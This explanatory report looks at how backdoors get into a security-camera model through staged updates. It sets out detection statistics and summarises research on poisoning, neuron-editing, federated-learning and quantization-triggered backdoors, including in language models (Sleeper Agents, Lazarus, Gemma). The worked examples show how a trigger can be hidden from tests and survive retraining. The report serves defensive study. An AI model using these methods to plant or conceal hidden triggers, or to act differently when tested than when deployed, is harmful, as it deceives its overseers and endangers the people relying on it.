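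| Day | Cameras with the new model | Ordinary fault (*r* = 0.01) | Rare trigger (*r* = 0.00001) | Trigger the attacker withholds (*r* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 99.995% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 100,000 | Almost 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 500,000 | Almost 100% | 46% | 0% |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 80% | 0% |

On the first day, the ordinary fault appears about 100 times and leads to about 10 reports. The rare trigger appears 0.1 times on average and leads to 0.01 reports. There is a 54% chance that the company will send the rare-trigger model to every camera without receiving any reports about it.

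The last column is the most realistic for a deliberate attack, because the attacker chose the jacket and can avoid wearing it until the rollout ends. Since *n* times zero is zero, adding more canaries doesn't help.

Even the 80% is too optimistic, because a report is useful only if someone recognizes it as a sign of a new problem. Uncompromised models also miss people, so suppose that the old model already led to 20 complaints a day from every 10,000 cameras. The ordinary fault would raise the first day's total from 20 to 30, a noticeable increase because random variation is usually about 4 or 5 complaints either way. The rare trigger would raise the daily average from 20 to 20.01, or from 2,000 to 2,001 across the whole fleet. The company would have to investigate that one extra complaint closely to learn that it was different.

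### What a quiet first day rules out

If *N* device-days pass without a report, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* reports per device-day, at 95% confidence (the statistical "rule of three"). At that rate, the chance of no reports would be exp(−3), or about 5%.

If there are no reports on the first day, the company has 10,000 device-days of data. The upper limit on the report rate is then 3/10,000, or 0.0003 reports per device-day, which would mean 300 reports a day across a million cameras. With *d* at 0.1, those 300 reports would correspond to about 3,000 missed people a day. If there are no reports on the second day either, the limit falls to about 27 reports a day. Both limits apply only if the attacker behaves the same way after the rollout as during it.

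The company can also calculate how much a day without reports should change its estimates. If it initially gave a 1% chance to the model having the ordinary fault, that chance falls to about 0.00005% after such a day. If it gave the same 1% to the rare trigger, the chance falls only to 0.99%. For a trigger that the attacker is withholding, the chance stays at 1%.

### Published tests on real software releases

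Software developers often have the same problem telling a real fault from normal day-to-day variation. Netflix researchers Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, explain why frequent checking makes it worse. A conventional test with a 1% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if engineers run it once. Netflix's developers were running such tests repeatedly to catch faults early, and each run added another chance of a false alarm.

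The researchers replaced these with sequential tests, which keep the stated false-alarm rate no matter how often someone checks the results. A random group of users got the new version of an app, and a control group kept the existing one. In one case, the new version made videos start more slowly, and the test detected the change after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped playback on several devices, and the test detected it in about 11 seconds. The older method would have needed 30 minutes or more.

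Two later articles report similar results. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) describes an Android release with a bug that crashed playback. A test on customer support calls found the difference almost immediately. That test is closer to the camera company's situation because it relied on people contacting support. In *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, Lindon and Kallus (2026) studied memory errors, which may take minutes or hours to crash a device. They split devices equally between the new and existing versions, compared how many in each group had failed so far, and also found the increase almost at once.

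All of these faults were common enough to change a measurement that someone was already collecting. Lindon and colleagues note that their method takes longer when events arrive slowly, and their formula for a test that engineers run once gives a rough estimate of how much longer. Measuring any difference between two distributions to within *w*, at 95% confidence, takes about 8.8/*w*² observations per group. For *w* = 0.01, that is 88,000 observations, or about nine days of data if each group has 10,000 cameras reporting one number a day. For *w* = 0.00001, it is 88 billion. A test for one particular rare event would need far fewer, but the company doesn't know which event to count.

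### When staging limits the spread

Staging works best on frequent, visible faults. Suppose the company needs a day to withdraw a model after the first report. With the ordinary fault, 10,000 cameras would miss about 100 people that day, while a million cameras would miss about 10,000. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty content update without staging it, and millions of Windows computers crashed.

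For a rare trigger, small stages help less than they appear to. If one appearance in ten leads to a report, an average of ten people will get past the cameras before the company receives its first report, whether the model is on 10,000 cameras or a million. Small stages spread those ten cases over a longer time and reduce the number of further cases while the company responds.

The choice of canaries also matters. Google picks users at random for each new release. Dataplicity, which makes software for managing remote devices, recommends canaries that have a representative workload, that support staff can reach, and whose failure would do little harm. These aims can conflict, because a bank is a poor place to try out a new camera model. A canary group chosen this way may therefore contain no banks, and a trigger that burglars use only at banks would never appear in it. Random selection within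 each type of customer, region and hardware version would avoid this, although a few important sites would then bear the risk of updating first.

Operators also need to check that each phase is the size they planned. Mender's *Deployment* explains that the service calculates phase sizes when the operator creates the rollout. If the operator used a filter to define the group and many devices later stop matching it, the first phase can cover every device that remains.

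### When staging adds to the spread

A canary stage that reveals no problems can make a bad model spread faster if engineers treat it as proof of safety. Starting the next group automatically builds in this mistake, because Bosch and hawkBit count a stage as successful when enough devices have installed the update. A company that relies on its canaries may also spend less on testing before release, when it could at least deliberately try unusual inputs.

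After the final stage, every camera still has the same model image and the same flaw. Staging delays this by three days, which probably won't deter an attacker who has spent months getting poisoned pictures into a training set.

Automatic installation also helps a backdoor spread by removing the owner's chance to refuse an update. *Edge-Assisted Over-the-Air Software Updates*, by Bhattacharjee, Mahmood and colleagues, tests wireless delivery of three vision models, of 47 to 175 megabytes, for use in vehicles. It lists as an advantage that manufacturers can push critical updates without waiting for the customer's approval. If owners could refuse, some cameras would stay on the old model and escape the new backdoor. But those cameras would also miss repairs, and few owners could judge a model. A better reason to tell owners about an update is that they might then watch for changes, which would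 raise *d*. Google doesn't notify users who receive an app through a staged rollout.

### Longer stages and better reporting

To have a 95% chance of at least one report, the company needs an *nTrd* of about 3. For the rare trigger, this means keeping the model on 10,000 canaries for 300 days, or on 100,000 cameras for 30 days. Either way, the backdoor would let about 30 people past during the trial. Longer stages are more useful for finding accidental faults that depend on the season, such as a failure to recognize people in snow. They reveal a date trigger only if they last past that date.

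Better reporting has the same effect as more canaries. If a reporting button in the owner's app raised *d* from 0.1 to 0.5, the 300 days would fall to 60. On-device alarms for suspicious inputs might raise *d* further, if they work.

### Holdback groups

A holdback group is a random set of devices that keeps the old version after the other devices have updated. The camera company could leave 10,000 cameras on version 7 for six months after it releases version 8. Both groups would have the same weather, holidays and network failures, so a difference between them would suggest that the model was the cause.

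Keeping 10,000 cameras off version 8 is one of the few measures that help after a rollout has ended. If a date trigger stops version 8 from sending alerts on 1 January, alerts stop on 990,000 cameras and continue on the other 10,000. The company can then rule out a network failure and start withdrawing the model the same day. The method from Lindon and Kallus suits a long comparison because it doesn't assume that conditions stay the same.

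A holdback group won't expose a handful of burglars in patterned jackets, because their effect on the totals is too small to see. It also won't help detect the backdoor if it was already in version 7. And the owners in the group go without the improvements in version 8, which is hard to justify if one of those improvements fixes a security problem.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, a camera runs both the old and new models on each picture but acts only on the old model's answer, so the new model can't suppress an alert during the trial. The camera records the cases where the two models disagree.

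With shadow running, an owner also doesn't have to notice a missed person. If someone in a patterned jacket walks past, the old model outputs "person", the new one outputs "no person", and the camera records the picture. On 10,000 cameras, the chance of recording the rare trigger at least once in a day is about 10%, compared with a 1% chance of a report in the ordinary first stage.

Somebody then has to find that picture. Suppose that each camera sees 20 people a day and the models disagree about 2% of them. The company would collect 4,000 disagreements a day, and the trigger would cause one every ten days on average. Sorting the pictures by clothing or other features might reveal a pattern once several pictures with the trigger had accumulated.

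The camera also needs enough memory and processing power for two models, and the smallest boards that Sudharsan and colleagues tested could barely run one. Sending pictures to the company raises privacy problems, particularly with cameras inside homes. If the old model has the same backdoor, their outputs match and the camera records nothing.

### More than one model in service

The company could train two models from different base models and datasets, and give each to half the fleet. An attacker who compromised one would then reach only 500,000 cameras.

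Suppose that each of the two models independently has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor. Using two models instead of one reduces the chance that the whole fleet is affected from 1% to 0.01%, but raises the chance that at least half of it is affected to almost 2%. The expected number of affected cameras remains 10,000. The lower risk of a failure of the entire fleet may be what matters most to a company whose cameras guard power stations, but the risk to the owner of a single camera is still 1%.

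Independence is also hard to achieve. If both base models learned from the same public dataset, one set of poisoned pictures could put the same backdoor into both. The company would also have to test, sign and repair two models while both were in use.

### When the update is the repair

Slow stages do harm when the fleet already has a bad model. Suppose that burglars have learned about the jacket and now use it 0.001 times per camera per day. The company releases a repaired model on the same four-day schedule. There are 990,000 unrepaired cameras on the first day, 900,000 on the second and 500,000 on the third. Together, they miss about 2,390 people whom they would have caught if the repair had reached every camera at once.

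An immediate release is also risky, because the repair might contain an ordinary fault. If that fault has a rate of 0.01 and takes a day to correct, a million cameras miss 10,000 people. With staging, the cameras would miss about 1,090 people on the first day (most of them because of the old backdoor) and another 2,390 when the company restarts the rollout with a corrected version. On these figures, an immediate release misses fewer people on average unless the repair has more than about a 27% chance of being faulty. A repair that could stop cameras from starting would need far more caution, since the company couldn't correct that fault remotely.

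Fixed deadlines can force the same choice. An example requirement from arc42, which publishes software architecture templates, is that an update must reach 99% of active devices within 48 hours. The camera company would have reached only 10% by then.

Microsoft advises companies to decide in advance who may shorten the waiting times in an emergency and under what conditions, and to run the usual checks alongside the faster release. For the cameras, even a one-hour first stage would reveal a model that crashes on startup, if the cameras report crashes automatically. That stage would have only about a 34% chance of producing a report of the ordinary fault.

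The safest model to release quickly is an older one that the company reissues under a new version number. It has already run on the whole fleet for months, so an ordinary fault would probably have appeared. But months without visible problems don't show that the model predates the backdoor.

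## Experiments on planting a backdoor and keeping it through later updates

If none of the company's older models is clean, it has to train a new one. Whether the new model is clean depends on where the backdoor entered and how much of the old model the company reuses. Researchers have studied both factors since 2017. Their experiments usually end with a finished model on a laboratory computer and do not cover packaging, signing or delivery to devices.

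### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a buyer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if it scores well on pictures the trainer has not seen. They used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied pictures of stop signs, added a sticker the size of a Post-it note to each sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs and put them in the training set. They made three backdoored models, one each for stickers showing a yellow square, a bomb and a flower.

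An untouched model classified 90.0% of ordinary signs correctly. The three backdoored models scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, so a buyer would have had little reason to reject them. When a stop sign carried the sticker, they classified it as a speed-limit sign in 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of cases. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and a backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Although this test used only one photograph, it showed that the trigger could work outside the dataset.

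The attacker in this experiment was a malicious trainer who controlled the data, the labels and the training settings. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, the attack worked when 10% of the training pictures carried the trigger. A company that collects its own pictures might well notice if one in ten showed the same odd sticker.

### 250 poisoned documents

Later studies of language models also described poisoning as a percentage, such as 0.1% of the training text. This assumes that an attacker must supply more material to poison a larger dataset. If so, larger datasets are safer. Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

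Researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers trained three models for each of 24 combinations of settings, 72 in total.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text without it, but the attack failed with 100. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They considered a rise of 50 enough to show visible damage, and successful attacks produced rises of more than 200.

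Results were similar for the largest model, where 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, and the smallest, where they made up 0.0035%. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

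This matters to the camera company because its base model may have been trained on a very large public collection of pictures. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of 10 million pictures, that would be 10,000 pictures. If a few hundred are enough at any size, enlarging the collection offers no protection and gives the attacker more places to hide them. But the experiments used language models and a simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples, so their figure of 250 shouldn't be used as a threshold for a small picture model.

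An attacker who does the fine-tuning can succeed with even fewer poisoned examples. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer. After ten poisoned examples, a downloadable model reliably wrote code that let outsiders run commands on the user's machine. The work cost less than $100 and took about an hour. A press account of one person's test is much weaker evidence than the results from the 72 trained models, but the attack fits the base-model route into the camera company's pipeline.

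### Changing a few neurons in a finished model

An attacker who can edit a trained model's weights can plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Lazarus, a method that does this by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units in a network that each turn their inputs into a number and pass it on. Large models contain many neurons that contribute almost nothing on ordinary inputs. Lazarus changes the weights of a few of these so that they respond to a trigger and push the model towards an output the attacker has chosen. The model's ordinary behaviour hardly changes because these neurons contributed so little to it before.

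The researchers tested the method on language models that operate computers by writing commands. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using 23 example sessions. The model then predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. The attack succeeded less often on Qwen3.6-27B, where editing six neurons gave a success rate of 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393.

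Ordinary tests would probably have missed the edits. The clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and each of two edited versions completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so chance could explain the four-task difference.

The researchers measured the success rates mainly on recorded sessions, by checking what the model would write next. Zeng and colleagues say that tests with freely acting agents are still needed to show how well complete attacks work. Microsoft, where they work, has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The skill required may be falling, though, since an AI coding agent, Claude Code, came up with the central idea on its own in February 2026.

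An intruder on the camera company's build server could make this kind of edit after the model has been evaluated. Comparing the model with its declared base may reveal the edit, and Help Net Security reports that Microsoft advises doing this for every model before deployment and after each update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few, so the comparison is more useful here than against a backdoor introduced through training data. It finds nothing if the base model already contains the same edit. A detector that worked without the original model caught 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones, but all the edited models in that test came from Lazarus.

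*Lazarus* edits the main body of the model. *BadEngram* (2026) changes only a separate memory component that some newer language models have, a large table of learned values. The model looks up short sequences of words in this table and mixes the results into its calculations. The attack succeeded on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and activated by mistake on 0.1% of matching inputs without it. Clean accuracy was 99.6%.

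When the researchers restored the clean memory values, the success rate fell to at most 0.32%. The backdoor therefore depended on the memory, and a company that checked only the main body would have found no changes there.

Both experiments used language models, so neither shows how easily someone could edit a camera model with 500,000 weights. The camera model has only two possible outputs, which leaves an attacker less to control. A small model may also have fewer idle neurons.

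### What each kind of update keeps

Suppose version 8 of the camera model has the jacket backdoor, and the company is preparing version 9 without knowing about it. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how the engineers train the new version.

Full retraining starts from random weights, so it removes the backdoor if the training pictures and software are clean. That is hard to ensure when nobody knows how the backdoor got in. If the poisoned pictures are still in the collection, the new model will learn the same behaviour from them. Starting from the same backdoored base model instead of random weights can also bring the backdoor back. The engineers might also use version 8 to label new pictures to save time. It would label people in patterned jackets "no person", and version 9 would learn from those labels.

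Fine-tuning the previous version takes less computation than training from scratch because it starts with the old weights. If none of the new pictures shows the jacket that triggers the backdoor, the backdoor causes no errors during fine-tuning, so the training doesn't specifically correct it.

A single neuron shows why this can leave a backdoor untouched. Many networks use neurons with the output

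max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*)

where *x* is the input, *w* is the neuron's list of weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose that *w*·*x* + *b* is above zero only when the picture contains the jacket pattern. On every other picture, the output is exactly zero, and it stays at zero if the weights change slightly. The model's errors therefore don't depend on those weights. Their gradient, which tells the training program how to correct them, is zero, so the program leaves them alone.

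Real backdoors are usually less separate than this. They may share neurons with ordinary features, so fine-tuning that adjusts those features can also disturb the backdoor. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Over 10,000 steps, an unused weight would shrink by only 0.1% with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.0001, but by about 63% with both set to 0.01. Two companies could therefore fine-tune the same backdoored model on the same clean pictures and get different results.

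Partial updates keep even more of the old model. The company might freeze the early layers and send out a new final layer, or train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the existing ones. Both save bandwidth. A backdoor in the frozen weights stays unchanged, although the new weights may change its effect. If the backdoor is in the replaced part, the update removes it, as restoring the memory values did in *BadEngram*.

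Some devices also personalize their model, for example by learning from alerts that the owner marks as wrong. Personalization typically uses few pictures and makes small changes, so it would probably leave the backdoor in place. An owner who marked a missed burglar in a patterned jacket might weaken the backdoor, but only on that camera. Personalization also gives each camera different weights, so the company can no longer check them all against one hash.

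### Retraining for Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues tested a partial update in 2017. In their scenario, a user downloads the backdoored US model and adapts it to Swedish traffic signs using clean pictures. The user retrains the last three layers from scratch and leaves the earlier layers unchanged, a common practice at the time. They compared the result with a model adapted from a US model without the backdoor.

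| Source of the Swedish model | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored model, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored model, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The sticker lowered the ordinary backdoored model's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for the untouched model. The backdoor had weakened but was still there. Some neurons in the last frozen layer had responded only to the sticker in the US model, and they also responded to it in the Swedish model.

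The researchers strengthened the effect by multiplying the weights leading into those neurons. This strengthened attack produced the 25% drop mentioned in the paper's summary. Accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, so a user with a good benchmark might have rejected the more heavily strengthened models.

### Further training of language models

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether backdoors in language models survive later training. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and larger models were more likely to keep it. The researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, so the study didn't show whether one learned from poisoned web text would last as long.

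In 2024, Zhang and colleagues poisoned the initial training text and found that a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish persisted through two common kinds of later training. Souly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive because the larger models in Zhang's study had seen less text than usual for their size. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Hu and colleagues used the initial training data to plant backdoors that run commands, and found that they survived later training on clean data.

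Souly and colleagues gave Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Once the attack worked nearly every time, they trained the model on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The attack's success rate declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. One version's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three such comparisons and didn't draw a rule from them. Clean training may eventually remove some backdoors, but a company can't work out from these results how much would be enough.

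Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack that is triggered by the length of the input and needs as few as 90 poisoned examples. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time.

Hardware can also keep a backdoor in place. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, which splits the attack between the model and the chip. At most three neurons in the model signal that the trigger is present, and a malicious circuit in the chip then changes the answer. Fine-tuning and pruning (removing weights or neurons that seem unimportant) did not weaken the attack. But someone must tamper with the chip's design or manufacture, so an attacker with access only to the update service could not carry out the attack.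 Without the malicious circuit, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of pictures with the trigger.

Given these results, fine-tuning is a poor way to clean a suspect model, though it may remove some backdoors. Quantizing the model afterward might weaken an existing backdoor, but researchers have also built backdoors that become active only when the model is quantized.

### A backdoor that starts working after adaptation

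A customer might scan a base model for backdoors before adapting it. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that is still inactive during such a scan. It activates only if the customer has adapted the model by visual prompt learning and the input contains a trigger. In visual prompt learning, the customer leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a pattern of pixels, such as a border. The device adds this pattern to every picture, which lets the model perform a new task.

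The attacker prepares for the customer's adaptation by imitating it during training. This training alternates between learning a border and adjusting the model so that the trigger works when a border is present. The attacker takes no part in the customer's own adaptation.

The trigger was a small white square in the corner of the picture. Before adaptation, one backdoored model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 0.10% of pictures with the square, the same rate as a clean model. After adaptation, a ResNet50 model gave the chosen answer for 98.66% of triggered pictures of animals and vehicles, 99.19% of those of house numbers, and 96.92% of satellite images with the trigger.

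The backdoored model could even score higher than the clean one on ordinary accuracy tests. On the animals and vehicles, adapted ResNet50 scored 91.04% with the backdoor and 51.58% without it, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored version on similar pictures. The backdoored version's accuracy on the original task fell from 76.15% to 72.03%, but a customer who compared the models only on the new task would have chosen it.

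The attacker has to guess that task roughly right. When Yang and colleagues prepared another model with a different but similar set of pictures, the attack succeeded 97.64% of the time. When they used faces instead, it still succeeded 79.26% of the time, but the adapted model's ordinary accuracy was only 11.50%, little better than guessing among ten possible answers.

Six published defences failed to stop the attack reliably. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, one suppressed the backdoor but damaged the model too much for it to be useful. The article also says that the attack depends on the customer following the provider's advice about which old answer should stand for which new one. It adds that researchers know of no deployed system where the attack has appeared.

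The camera company fine-tunes its weights rather than learning a border, so the success rates don't apply directly to its update pipeline. The experiment is still a reason for the company to repeat its security tests after the last adaptation step, because a clean scan of the downloaded model is weak evidence against a behaviour that works only after adaptation.

### When cameras send updates back

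In the pipeline described so far, the company sends models to the cameras. In federated learning, the cameras also send back changes to the model, so the company can learn from pictures taken inside people's homes without collecting them.

In each round, the server sends the current model to a sample of cameras. Each one trains the model briefly on its own pictures and returns the changes to its weights. The server averages the changes and adds the result to the shared model. If *m* cameras take part and camera *i* returns a change *Δᵢ*, the new weights are

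*w*(new) = *w*(old) + (*Δ*₁ + *Δ*₂ + … + *Δₘ*)/*m*

An attacker who has broken into one camera can overcome the averaging by sending a larger change. Suppose 100 cameras take part and the other 99 cameras' changes to one weight roughly cancel out. To raise that weight by 0.05, the attacker sends a change of 5, which averages to about 0.05. The attacker can do the same for every weight in the model. If the company then packages and signs the shared model, the attacker's changes can reach all the other cameras through a valid update.

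*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al., 2018) showed that one malicious participant, selected for a single round, could plant a backdoor that immediately reached 100% success. In a word-prediction test with 80,000 participants, eight malicious ones were enough for 50% success.

Wingarz and colleagues report that some attack goals and models require many malicious participants or repeated rounds. They also note that a shared model slowly recovers after an attack stops, because honest devices keep training it. A camera that only poisons its own pictures, without enlarging the change it sends to the shared model, must keep taking part until late in the training. The model takes longer to recover from targeted changes to its weights. If the company releases a version from soon after the attack, later recovery on the server won't help the cameras until they receive another update.

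### Limiting the influence of one camera

Robust aggregation replaces the simple average with a calculation that gives extreme changes less influence. The server might use the median or shrink any change above a set size. If it limits each camera to a change of 0.1 for one weight, the attacker's change of 5 becomes 0.1 and moves the average by only 0.001. In practice, the limit usually applies to the whole update rather than to each weight.

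In 2019, Sun and colleagues found that limiting the size of updates and adding a little random noise weakened backdoor attacks on a model that recognises handwritten characters, without harming its ordinary accuracy. In 2020, Wang and colleagues got backdoors past several such defences by tying them to rare inputs. Honest participants seldom have these inputs, so their updates seldom correct the backdoor. Wingarz and colleagues also report successful attacks on systems designed to tolerate malicious participants.

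A strict defence can also discard useful information. If only a few cameras are in snowy places, their changes may look as unusual as an attacker's. To protect privacy, some systems use secure aggregation, which reveals only the combined changes to the server. The server then can't inspect each camera's contribution without additional cryptographic checks.

### How many malicious cameras are realistic

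Laboratory experiments often give the attacker control of a large share of the participants. The table shows what that would mean for the camera company if it selected 100 of its million cameras at random each round. The figures are invented for illustration and based on the assumption that honest cameras don't undo the attacker's changes.

| Malicious cameras | Average number in a round | Average wait for the first one | Rounds needed to move a weight by 0.05 under the 0.1 limit |
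|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 rounds | About 500,000 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.1 | About 10 rounds | About 500 |
| 200,000 (20%) | 20 | 1 round | 3 |

A single compromised camera can be enough once the server selects it, but at one round a day that would take about 27 years on average. An attacker with 1,000 cameras would wait about ten days and would then face the size limit. An attacker who controlled 200,000 cameras could carry out the attack quickly, but could already switch those cameras off without touching the shared model.

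*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) argued that many earlier studies had assumed far more malicious participants than an attacker could plausibly control in a large production system. With realistic numbers, simple defences worked well. The tests covered attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, so the result is less reassuring about backdoors, which can affect rare inputs without changing overall accuracy.

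The number of malicious participants also depends on how easily an attacker can create fake ones. Wingarz and colleagues warn about Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many devices. Some attacks that damage the model generally don't require the fake participants to have training pictures. If the server accepts anyone who knows the camera's software protocol, one computer could pose as thousands of cameras. Giving every camera its own hardware-protected key would force the attacker to buy or break into a real camera for each participant.

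## Experiments on backdoors that appear only in the deployed model

The weights pass through a converter before any camera runs them, whether they come from the company's own computers or from thousands of cameras. Engineers often test the model before conversion. Since 2021, researchers have built models whose backdoor has no effect in the version engineers test but works in the version devices run.

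### What changes between testing and use

Besides quantizing a model's weights, the converter may prune some of them. A compiler then rewrites the model's calculations for a particular processor, for example by merging two steps or adding numbers in a different order. The camera's chip and its runtime library (the software that carries out the calculations) may also use whole numbers where the engineers' computers used fractions.

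The converter must also set a step size for the values that pass between the model's layers. Engineers give it a small set of sample pictures, called a calibration set, and it records how large those values become.

Converting a clean model for deployment changes very little. When Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) converted nine clean image models to 8 bits in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, accuracy changed by at most 0.06 percentage points. Engineers therefore have some reason to expect test results from before conversion to hold afterward.

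Testing the 32-bit version is also easier. Ma and colleagues point out that existing backdoor scanners are designed for 32-bit models. Their PC took about 6 seconds to run an 8-bit model on one picture, because the software did not suit its processor. At that speed, the camera company's 10,000 test pictures would take about 17 hours. A company that sells several kinds of camera may convert the same model differently for each, and would then have to test each version.

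### Three weights near a rounding boundary

The camera company's converter uses a step size of 0.01. Suppose two weights are 0.2349 and 0.2351. The converter stores them as 23 and 24, and the camera reads them back as 0.23 and 0.24. The difference between them has grown fiftyfold, from 0.0002 to 0.01.

Now suppose that one neuron looks for the pattern on the burglar's jacket. It has three inputs, one for each colour in the pattern, and an input is 1 if that colour is present and 0 if it isn't. The neuron's output is

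max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ − 0.71)

and all three weights are 0.2351. When the full pattern appears, the 32-bit model calculates 3 × 0.2351 − 0.71 = −0.0047, so the output is zero. The 8-bit model calculates 3 × 0.24 − 0.71 = 0.01, so the neuron responds. If only two of the colours are present, the output is zero in both versions. Later layers can amplify the small response until it changes "person" to "no person".

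Rounding lets an attacker hide a backdoor because many different weights produce the same stored number. For example, every weight between 0.235 and 0.245 becomes 24. An attacker who controls training can therefore look for 32-bit weights that behave well in tests but round to a backdoored model.

### Backdoors at 8 and 4 bits

In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) trained image models to behave normally at 32 bits but respond to a trigger after quantization. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the picture. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

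| Model | Attack success at 32 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Clean accuracy at 32 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.3% | 30.8% | 96.2% | 85.7% | 81.6% |
| ResNet18 | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% | 93.3% | 88.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 92.3% | 79.8% |

A tenth of the pictures belong to the attacker's chosen class, so success rates near 10% probably mean that the trigger has no effect. Unlike the other models' backdoors, VGG16's was partly visible at 32 bits and hardly grew stronger at 8 bits. The loss of accuracy at 4 bits would not necessarily alarm an engineer, since the accuracy of a clean MobileNetV2 fell further, to 66.8%.

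The researchers also made models that stopped working after quantization. One ResNet18's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 10%, no better than guessing. Any test of the converted file would expose that attack. In a subtler version, the 8-bit ResNet18 misclassified one chosen picture in nine out of ten trials while its overall accuracy stayed at about 93%.

A server that collects model changes from cameras could also produce a model with this kind of backdoor. In a simulation of federated learning with 100 participants, five malicious ones raised the backdoor's success rate in the 4-bit model from 20% to 81% over 350 rounds, while the rate in the 32-bit model stayed below 20%. A company that tested only the shared 32-bit model would have missed most of the effect.

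Retraining the whole model on a small set of clean images removed the backdoor, which should help companies that fine-tune every layer of a downloaded model before converting it. Retraining only the last layer for a new task was less effective. The adapted model put 70% of images containing the trigger in a single class, although not the one the attacker had chosen.

### Attacks on commercial conversion tools

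Ma and colleagues attacked models that users convert with TensorFlow Lite, Google's tool for running models on phones and small devices. They did not modify the tool. They began with a backdoored model and adjusted its 32-bit weights to suppress the backdoor, while keeping the rounded weights that conversion produces almost unchanged.

Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the trigger succeeded between 0.2% and 1.0% of the time before conversion and at least 98.8% afterward. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 93.9% before conversion and 93.5% after. The attack also worked with another tool, PyTorch Mobile, where conversion raised the success rate from 0.7% to 99.5%.

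Changing the calibration pictures is a poor defence against a backdoor that depends on rounded weights. The researchers tried 100 pictures from the original dataset, a similar dataset or a collection of traffic signs. The backdoor succeeded at least 99.7% of the time in each case, although the traffic signs lowered clean accuracy by almost two percentage points.

Ma and colleagues reported the problem to Google. They say the TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the tool could not fix it, because the weakness comes from quantizing finished models in general.

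### Language models that change without a trigger

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, repeated a 2024 attack on language models in which quantization itself activates the backdoor, so the user doesn't have to type a special phrase. In one test, the 32-bit version of Gemma-2B used the attacker's keyword in 0.07% of its answers. The 8-bit version used it in 92.9%, and versions in two 4-bit formats used it in 80.4% and 89.3%.

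In another test, 49% of the code that StarCoder-1B wrote at 32 bits was secure, compared with 2.7% at 8 bits. A third attack raised the rate at which Gemma-2B refused reasonable requests from 2.4% to 60.7% in one of the 4-bit formats.

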